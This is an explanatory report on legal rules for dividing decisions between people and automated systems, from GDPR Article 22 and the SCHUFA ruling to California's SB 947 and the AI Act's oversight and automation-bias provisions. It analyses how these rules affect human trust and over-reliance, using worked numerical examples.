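# Regulatory instruments for dividing tasks between people and automated systems, and their effects on trust and reliance

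## Dividing work between people and machines, and what trust and reliance mean

Many laws regulate how people and automated systems share work. Some reserve a task, or the final decision in it, for a person. Others require organisations to teach their staff about a system's limits or to tell the public that they use one. Some require a system to pass an assessment before it is sold, or determine who is liable when it fails. Legislators mostly pass such rules to promote safety, fairness or accountability, but the results depend a good deal on the people who work with the systems. For example, a law that requires a bank clerk to approve every loan achieves little if the clerk approves whatever the software recommends.

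So we need to find out both how much the clerk trusts the software and how much the clerk relies on it. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and a law can change either one without changing the other. Both ideas come from automation research that is decades older than any law on artificial intelligence (AI).

### Function allocation

Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a task a person does and which a machine does. Research on it began with air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a plan for the US board developing the country's future air-navigation system, made eleven comparisons between people and the machines of the day. It rated people better at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information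 for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from many observations to a general principle), and exercising judgement. It rated machines better at five: reacting fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which includes computation), and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever side does it better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, observed that almost any study of the subject still starts from the list, although critics object that a machine changes the work left to people instead of just filling a gap in it. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than many of their readers, comparing people only with "present-day machines" and writing that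 they could not foresee what engineers would build later. Their caution was wise, since people are no longer clearly better than machines at pattern perception and long-term storage.

For a lawmaker, the more useful part of the 1951 report may be its warning against having people monitor machines, a job that many later laws give them. The report described four possible roles for people in a future air traffic control system: none at all, monitoring automatic equipment, performing certain critical functions while machines do the rest, and keeping control with help from better displays and computers. Fitts and colleagues distrusted the monitoring role because people who sit through long inactive stretches grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They advised having machines monitor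 people instead, for instance with equipment that makes it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They presented this as a hypothesis for researchers to test, and the chairman of the committee that commissioned the work noted in his foreword that others might dispute it.

Dividing work by a list of strengths assigns each function entirely to people or to machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead separates a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and lets designers vary the degree of automation at each stage.

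In a loan application, for example, the gathering stage involves collecting details of the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. A clerk can ask for payslips, or software can pull the records from the bank's files and a credit bureau. The analysis stage turns those records into an estimate, such as a 6% chance that the applicant will not repay. At the deciding stage, the bank compares the estimate with its policy and decides whether to approve the loan. At the acting stage, it pays out the money or sends a refusal letter.

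The degrees of automation are easiest to see at the deciding stage. The software might do nothing, recommend approval and wait for the clerk to agree, approve the loan unless the clerk objects within an hour, or approve it and notify the clerk afterwards. A bank can fully automate the gathering and analysis of information but have the software only recommend a decision, and many would describe the result as a human decision.

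That description is accurate but incomplete. Suppose the credit bureau has mixed up the applicant with a defaulter of the same name. The error enters at the gathering stage, the analysis turns it into a bad score, and the clerk sees a tidy file with a low score. A law that reserves the decision for the clerk doesn't change the two earlier stages, and the clerk can correct the mistake only by redoing some of the gathering by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues made the related point that the degree of automation should be chosen carefully because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

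### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

The standard account of trust in machines is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from human-factors research, which studies how people work with equipment. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either another person or a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the user then does, either following the system's output or leaving a task to it.

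Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain of steps taken from social psychology. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The clerk believes that the credit score has predicted defaults well, comes to trust it, intends to follow it, and follows it. Circumstances can break the chain near the end. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They also list workload and the operator's self-confidence among the influences on reliance. People may also rely on a system they distrust. A clerk with ninety files to clear by five o'clock may distrust the score and follow it anyway. If the bank requires a written justification for every departure from the software's recommendation, reliance will probably rise while trust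 stays the same or falls.

The most widely used definition of trust in 2004, according to Lee and See, came from research on organisations. It defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Lee and See preferred to define trust as an attitude because a definition that combines attitude, intention and behaviour makes it hard to separate the effect of trust from other effects, such as that of a heavy workload. Their choice also helps in studying law, because some legal rules require behaviour and others supply information, and using one word for both attitude and behaviour would make it unclear which had changed.

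Whose trust is at stake also matters. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay in a psychology magazine, describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI tool to draw up treatment plans. One applies the plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. Most readers will feel better about the second hospital, and the essay cites strong evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a human takes part. Evidence that the human catches the tool's errors is much weaker. A doctor's signature does not make a plan more accurate, so patients' trust can rise while the doctor's reliance on the tool and the quality of treatment stay the same.

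### When reliance goes wrong

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied much of the vocabulary for poor reliance on automation, including "misuse" for relying on it too much and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Plainer terms are now common. Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and not when it is wrong.

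People have long relied too much on some automated systems and too little on others. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers forget how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, an alarm that detects every fault but also sounds in 1% of healthy cases will be false about ten times for every time it is true, and the people who hear it will learn to ignore it.

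Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the people who must run them, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine does not. Abuse is a fault of function allocation, in which the user usually has no say, and it can lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. The term overlaps with over-reliance, which means following a wrong output, but either can occur without the other. A clerk who approves files unread shows automation bias even if every output is right, while one who checks a file thoroughly, finds nothing wrong and approves a bad loan has followed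 a wrong output without showing the bias.

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Trust that is well calibrated on average is still of limited use, because a clerk may know that the software is right four times in five without knowing which answers to doubt. Lee and See therefore also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether a person trusts particular functions and modes of the system or only the system as a whole.

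### A hundred cases

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. A user sees each answer and either follows it or chooses the opposite.

| | System right (80 cases) | System wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User follows | 78 | 15 |
| User rejects | 2 | 5 |

The user accepts 15 of the system's 20 wrong outputs, so over-reliance is 75%, and rejects 2 of its 80 right outputs, so under-reliance is 2.5%. The final answer is right in the 78 cases where the user accepts a right output and the 5 where the user rejects a wrong one, so joint accuracy is 83%. The system alone would have scored 80%. By reviewing 100 cases, the user corrects five errors and introduces two, a net gain of three right answers.

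A second user follows 65 of the 80 right outputs and only 2 of the 20 wrong ones. Over-reliance drops to 10% and under-reliance rises to almost 19%, but joint accuracy is still 83% (65 plus 18). If a training course turned the first user into the second, its provider could truthfully claim a large cut in over-reliance, but the bank's customers would receive as many wrong decisions as before.

A questionnaire on trust would not reveal any of this. If both users rated the statement "I trust this system" six out of seven, their answers would not show which outputs each of them followed or which outputs were wrong. The overall rate of agreement with the system is only slightly more informative. The first user agreed in 93 cases, but 93 agreements could also consist of all 80 right outputs and 13 wrong ones (87% joint accuracy), or of 73 right outputs and all 20 wrong ones (73%). Detecting over-reliance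 and under-reliance requires knowing the correct answers and sorting the cases by them. Even then, the user might have reached the same answer alone in some of the 93 cases, so careful experimenters record the user's own judgement before showing the system's.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, used entropy, information theory's measure of uncertainty, to calculate how much of a choice was the user's own. If X is the user's choice and Y is the system's output, the user's share is H(X|Y) / H(X), which is the uncertainty about the choice once the output is known, divided by the uncertainty before it is known. A user who copies every output scores 0, and one whose choices are unrelated to the outputs scores 1. If yes and no outputs are equally common and a user departs from 7% of each, the share is about 0.37. A high share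 doesn't mean the choices are good, since a user who tossed a coin would score 1.

In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer compared participants' actual contribution with the contribution their model predicted and with participants' own ratings. The three agreed closely except among participants who were poor at the task and had a much better aid. These participants relied on the aid less than they should have. When a system far outperforms its user, the user's contribution will be small even if the formal rules give them a major role.

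### What laws act on

Legal instruments regulate different aspects of how people and automated systems share work. A task restriction forbids automating a task, or reserves the task or its final decision for a person. The most common form is the human review requirement, which lets a system propose a decision but requires a person to check it before it takes effect. An awareness duty concerns what the system's operators and overseers know about its limits and their own likely errors. A disclosure duty obliges an organisation to tell affected people or the public that an automated system is involved. Conformity assessment requires the maker or an outside body to show that a system meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Liability rules determine who pays for failure. Douer and Meyer write that responsibility traditionally lay with the user unless something unexpected had happened,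 and that manufacturers could share it if, for instance, their product fell short of legal requirements or standards. User monitoring checks the user's conduct directly, as when a car checks that its driver is watching the road.

Lawmakers often combine several regulatory instruments, as the European Union did in its AI Act, so it is hard to tell which one had an effect.

### What the evidence can show

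Theory can indicate whether an instrument should raise or lower reliance and what would have to be true of users for it to work, but not how large the effect is.

Experiments come closest to filling in the table above. The experimenter knows the correct answers, can randomly give half the participants a warning or a veto, and can count the cases in all four cells. But experiments are less realistic than actual work, because participants usually face low stakes for an hour or so, without a manager or a backlog. De Winter and Dodou make a similar complaint about function allocation research, where investigators have tested many of the newer models only in the laboratory.

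Surveys measure attitudes, so they are good evidence about trust, and they can include people who never operate the system, such as patients or loan applicants. But they only measure reliance through what respondents report or predict about their own behavior.

Observing deployed systems shows how people work under real pressure, but researchers often can't tell which decisions were correct. A bank might find from its logs that clerks agreed with the software in 93% of cases, but it can't tell how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, because they never got the loan.

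Accident investigations and court records describe individual failures in great detail, often including what the operator saw and when, but they cover only failures. Of the hundred cases in the example, only the 17 with a wrong final answer could reach an investigator or a judge. Such records can therefore show that over-reliance happened and how, but not how common it is.

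## What the law requires: tasks and decisions reserved for people

Statutes show what legislators expect people to do with automated systems, not what people actually do, and those expectations vary a good deal. Some restrictions bar software from a task entirely. Others let software do nearly everything as long as a person takes some part in the decision. The weakest let software decide alone but give the affected person a right to reach a human afterwards.

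All of these laws have to settle what counts as human involvement. A law that only requires a person to sign is easy for organisations to follow and for regulators to check. Requiring the person to think about the case protects people better, but regulators will struggle to check whether they did.

### Tasks that software may not do

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, one of the strictest restrictions. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and for supplementary work such as keeping notes, if they take full responsibility for its output. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. They may have it draft a treatment plan only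 if they review and approve the plan.

Most of this is easy to test. An investigator can open an account with a company that advertises AI therapy and see whether a person or a program answers. Treatment plans are harder to check because a therapist's signature doesn't show how long they spent considering the plan. The state would have to compare AI drafts with the final plans, or ask therapists to explain particular choices. The Act also exempts self-help material that does not purport to offer therapy, so it probably does little to stop people from confiding in a general-purpose chatbot.

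California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, forbids the software that health insurers use to judge medical necessity to deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may still approve treatment without human review, so the Act protects patients against wrongful denials but leaves insurers to prevent wrongful approvals themselves.

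An insurer's logs would reveal the worst violations. A doctor who signed 60 denials in ten minutes would have averaged ten seconds on each, too little time to consider a patient's medical history. Logs are less useful for detecting a doctor who keeps each file open for five minutes and then agrees with the software every time.

According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the July 2026 version of another California bill, AB 1979, banned AI from independently performing clinical functions and from directing unlicensed staff in functions that require a licence. Without the second ban, a clinic could evade the first by hiring an untrained worker to carry out the software's instructions and truthfully reporting that a human had performed every procedure. The bill also required clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff could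 exercise independent judgement when a decision-support system informed a patient's care.

Governments have not yet agreed on any comparable rule for weapons. In November 2026, they decided in Geneva to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026).

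### Decisions that may not rest on software alone

The best-known restriction on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

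Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

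The word "solely" is difficult to apply because a bank could employ a clerk to click "approve" under each recommendation, and a person would then have taken part in every decision. In guidance adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They still count a decision as solely automated if staff routinely apply the system's output without any real influence on the result. A regulator can test for that influence by asking how often reviewers depart from the output, what information they see and what happens to them when they disagree.

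An organisation might also try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, so that one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. The work was split this way in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, withheld the factors it used and their weights. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated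 decision.

The CJEU applied three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. The score's effects depended on how lenders used it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank would almost always refuse a loan if the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing it is a decision under Article 22.

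The CJEU reasoned in part that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law that might have provided one, because it regulates the use of scores but not their production.

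Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. The same score from the same formula could therefore be an automated decision at one bank and only information at another. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 55. The score clearly plays a determining role at the first bank and perhaps not at the second, but the court set no threshold.

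The CJEU in effect made reliance a legal test, which a regulator can apply by checking loan records to see how often banks follow low scores. This rate cannot show whether a bank relies on the scores too much, since the first bank's 97 refusals might all be correct.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, an organisation could use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the text moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' first compromise text appeared to remove the change to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A revised text in May restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing,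 subject to exceptions, as Agence Europe reported in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on their negotiating position on the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a text.

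The United Kingdom has already loosened its own version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may make significant decisions solely by machine on most of the legal grounds for processing personal data. Fully automated decisions that use sensitive data remain banned, with narrow exceptions. A lender in Manchester can therefore refuse loans automatically because this serves its legitimate interests, while a lender in Munich can do so only if automation is necessary for the contract, the applicant explicitly consents or a law authorises it.

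The UK Act is clearer than the GDPR about what human involvement means. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A regulator could look at the reviewer's authority, the time spent and the record of disagreements, which is much the same evidence as in the EU. But a finding that human involvement was not meaningful has less effect in the UK. Unless sensitive data is involved, a British lender can usually keep its automated decisions after such a finding if it offers safeguards. UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

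In one narrow area, the EU's AI Act goes beyond banning sole reliance on a system and specifies what else must support a decision. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may use a system to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to criminal activity. The officer must therefore have evidence that did not come from the prediction, which a court can ask to see.

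### Decisions that a person must check

California has applied a similar idea to discipline and dismissal at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers systems that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion. It excludes calculators, databases and spam filters.

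An employer's duties under the law depend on how much it relied on the system. It may not rely solely on a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on a system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision, but it has no duty to corroborate anything if it relies on the output less than that.

SB 947 does not define "solely" or "primarily". SB 7, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, used the same two words. In *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* (2026), the law firm Fisher Phillips warned that employers had no clear guidance on the difference between them. Employers also have a reason to describe their reliance as modest. SB 947 partly counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily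 rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This is sensible because a dismissed employee can rarely see how much weight a manager gave to a score.

The reviewer may corroborate the decision with supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. The reviewer may also use the data that went into the system's output, which is a weakness because checking the output against that data will not reveal errors in the data. If warehouse software credits one worker's scans to another, the first worker's low score will match the scan records, and the employer can report that a human corroborated the dismissal.

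An earlier version of the bill might have prevented this. In June 2026 it still required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). It also covered independent contractors and "deactivation", meaning cutting a worker off from a platform such as a ride-hailing app. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that "worker" became "employee" and deactivation dropped out of the main provisions. An article in the National Law Review still advises employers to confirm that reviewers can verify outputs independently, which is good advice, although the word "independently" does not appear in the final text.

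The most demanding rule in SB 947 bars an employer from using an output to discipline or dismiss anyone if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A person therefore has to find a reason to accept the output, whereas under many review procedures it stands unless someone finds a reason to reject it. This difference should make it harder for people to accept outputs without examining them. The employer can still dismiss the employee based on other evidence.

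It is uncertain how many decisions the law will affect. Labour groups that supported the bill cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its analysis. In it, 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those said they let it make final decisions without human input. If this is roughly right, the ban on sole reliance concerns about 12% of managers (20% of 60%). Another 48% use AI but keep a human involved, and the corroboration rule matters more for them. These figures are only a rough guide because managers reported their own behaviour and the survey covered decisions such as pay rises.

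California's Labor Commissioner could test compliance by asking an employer for every output that its reviewers refused to corroborate. If reviewers handled 2,000 outputs in two years and rejected none, either the software is very good or the reviewers aren't checking its outputs. A more direct test would be to give a second reviewer the same personnel files without the software's output and compare the conclusions. SB 947 doesn't require such tests, nor does it require that the reviewer have any training, a minimum amount of time or the authority to overrule a manager. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although a petitioner in court can also seek punitive damages. Employers and unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

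Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets more specific requirements for reviewers of remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule will apply from December 2027, together with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems of this type.

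The effect of requiring two reviewers depends on whether they judge matches "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If they judge independently and both must confirm a match, they will confirm only 9% of the false matches (0.3 × 0.3) but also only 81% of the true ones (0.9 × 0.9), so the rule reduces over-reliance and increases under-reliance. If the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict, the figures stay at 30% and 90%.

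Article 14(5) is easier to audit than SB 947. The AI Act requires the logs of these systems to identify the people who verified each result, so an inspector can check for two names and two times of entry. The logs don't prove that the second person looked at the faces before agreeing. To test that, an inspector could insert matches known to be false and count how many the reviewers confirm. The two-person rule also has a large exemption: it does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do the most harm in those fields.

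None of these requirements guarantees that review will improve decisions, which is a matter for experiments.

### A human afterwards

The mildest rules allow automated decisions and require human involvement only if someone objects. The GDPR requires this safeguard when an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception. Under the UK Act, it is the main protection for people subject to automated decisions that do not use sensitive data. The organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention when they ask for it.

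A right to human review on request can help only those who use it. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and 5% of both the rightly and the wrongly refused ask for a review. Even a perfect reviewer would correct only five of the 100 errors. People with good cases may well complain more often than others, but many will not know that the software made a mistake, and some will have borrowed elsewhere before they get an answer. The reviewer also does not see applicants whom the software wrongly accepted, since they have no reason to object.

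The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who work through apps. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can also demand an explanation and a review of automated decisions, and the platform must answer review requests in writing within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, notes that the right to review covers decisions that a system supports as well as those it takes. This avoids much of the trouble with "solely", because a platform cannot refuse a review just because a manager had some part in the decision. Dismissed drivers have had to argue this issue in court under the GDPR. Ponce Del Castillo also warns that weaker GDPR rights to information could leave platform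 workers with less evidence when they challenge a decision, even if the Directive stays the same.

Regulators can check how a right to review works in practice by tracking requests, delays and reversals. Inspectors can also read several written answers to see whether they discuss the individual cases or repeat the same paragraph. A low reversal rate may mean that the original decisions were sound or that the reviewers defer to the system, and an inspector would have to re-examine a sample of cases to tell which.

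### The rules compared

| Rule | What a person must do | How a regulator could test it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy Act | Conduct the therapy; approve any AI-drafted treatment plan | Use the service as a client; compare drafts with final plans | In force |
| California SB 1120 | Decide, as a qualified clinician, whether care is medically necessary before any denial | Check who signed each denial and how long they took | In force |
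| GDPR Article 22 | Have real influence on significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Measure how often decisions follow the output | In force; amendments under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Take a meaningful part in decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions; otherwise intervene on request | Examine reviewers' authority and disagreements; count requests and reversals | In force |
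| California SB 947 | Corroborate discipline or dismissal that rests primarily on a system | Ask for rejected outputs; repeat reviews without the output | Applies from July 2027 |
| AI Act Article 14(5) | Verify each biometric match separately, by two people | Inspect logs; insert false matches | Applies from December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Decide on suspensions and terminations; answer requests for review in writing | Read the answers; re-examine a sample of cases | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

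## What the law requires: awareness and disclosure

Some laws regulate what people know about the division of work rather than the division itself. Awareness duties concern the people who operate a system, such as a bank clerk who sees a credit score on the screen and needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. Disclosure duties concern the people who receive a system's output, such as a customer who types a question into the bank's chat window. The customer can't correct the system, but if they know that software is answering, they can check the answer elsewhere or ask for a person.

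Both kinds of duty supply information and leave people to decide what to do with it, so they may change trust without changing reliance.

### What overseers of high-risk systems must know

The AI Act's most detailed awareness duties cover high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. These duties will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act divides them between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

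Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe, among other things, the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures for human oversight.

Article 14(4), as consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

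In the bank's case, the software company might state in its instructions that scores are unreliable for people who moved to the country less than two years ago, and design the screen to flag those applicants. The bank would train its clerks to look for other evidence about them and authorise the clerks to approve a loan despite a low score.

But the software company can pass on only what it knows. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a checklist for providers that build recruitment systems on another company's language model. One item covers the tools that help recruiters understand why a candidate received a particular score. A provider may struggle to complete this item, because the Act entitles it only to fairly general documentation about the model, and trade secrecy can restrict even that. Punzi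 and colleagues warn that deployers may then find it hard to oversee the system meaningfully.

The Act relies on written agreements between the companies to fill this gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, made breaches of that duty punishable by a fine. It also allows the Commission to limit Articles 13 and 14 for some products if existing safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which products.

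### Remaining aware of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b), on automation bias, is an odd provision for a product safety law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. The Commission included it in its first draft in April 2021. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final preamble doesn't repeat this. There is little other explanation in the legislative history.

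The provision requires that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the ...". This covers both accepting scores without reading them and following wrong ones. The word "remain" suggests that a warning on a clerk's first day is not enough if the clerk later forgets it. But the provision requires only awareness, and doesn't directly require clerks to accept fewer wrong scores.

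Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual and do nothing more. They argue for a stricter reading of Article 14. Because it requires that people can oversee the system effectively, the provider's measures must actually make overseers aware of the bias and reduce it. Courts will have to decide whether this reading is correct. It fits the purpose of the article, but providers can reasonably argue from the wording that a person can be "enabled" to remain aware of something and still not be aware of it.

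The duty also has gaps. Article 6(3) lets a provider in a sensitive field such as credit or education assess its own system and conclude that it poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can lead people to over-rely even on a system that is only meant to support them. They propose requiring providers to check their safeguards against this bias before using the exception.

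Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA judgment, a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR when the provider and deployer have met all their oversight duties, because the court looked at how far the score determined the loan decision. A bank's decisions could therefore count as automated even if its clerk understands automation bias, if the clerk still refuses nearly everyone with a low score.

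### The provider's duty and the deployer's workplace

Article 14(4)(b) puts the duty on the provider, although many causes of automation bias arise in the deployer's workplace. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many files a clerk handles, what training the clerk receives and whether anyone holds the clerk accountable for mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier list all of these among the factors that psychologists associate with the bias, along with tiredness and the difficulty of the task.

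Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by interpreting Article 26(2), which requires deployers to give overseers the "necessary" training and support. They argue that this should include awareness of automation bias, the only bias that legislators thought important enough to name. They call this reading plausible, though the article does not mention automation bias.

Article 14(3) also allows the provider to identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. A software company could therefore state in the instructions that no clerk should review more than 30 files a day. However, Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out such measures. The company also has a commercial reason not to set a limit of 30 if its competitors set 60 or no limit.

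### Proving a breach

A regulator can't observe awareness directly, but that alone doesn't make the duty unenforceable, since criminal courts routinely infer intent from evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias, if it occurs, could serve as evidence that the provider or deployer failed to make overseers aware of it. The evidence would be imperfect, because a clerk who knows about automation bias may still approve a file too quickly at the end of the day, and one who has never heard of it may be careful by temperament.

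The regulator would then have to prove the bias, and a single decision is rarely enough. Suppose clerks approve a certain kind of bad loan in 40 of 100 cases when they work alone, and in 60 of 100 when the software recommends approval. If the recommendation never makes anyone more likely to refuse, 40 of those 60 approvals would have happened anyway. For any one clerk who approved such a loan, the odds are two to one that the software made no difference. Comparing 100 files would make the effect obvious, but legal proceedings often concern a single decision.

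Investigators could re-enact the work as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive in most cases. Standardised tests of a person's susceptibility to automation bias might eventually help, but psychologists still dispute how well the nearest precedent, the Implicit Association Test for unconscious social bias, predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will probably rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers learned about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

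Even an expert may not know which decisions were correct. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The overseer may still judge it fair, which is understandable with so few candidates, because one more woman would have raised the figure to 100%. The overseer must also follow EU non-discrimination law, which depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. If the overseer accepts the list, it is hard to tell whether this was automation bias or sound judgement.

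The difficulty is even greater in court proceedings, another high-risk field. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is through another one.

### The risk of too much doubt

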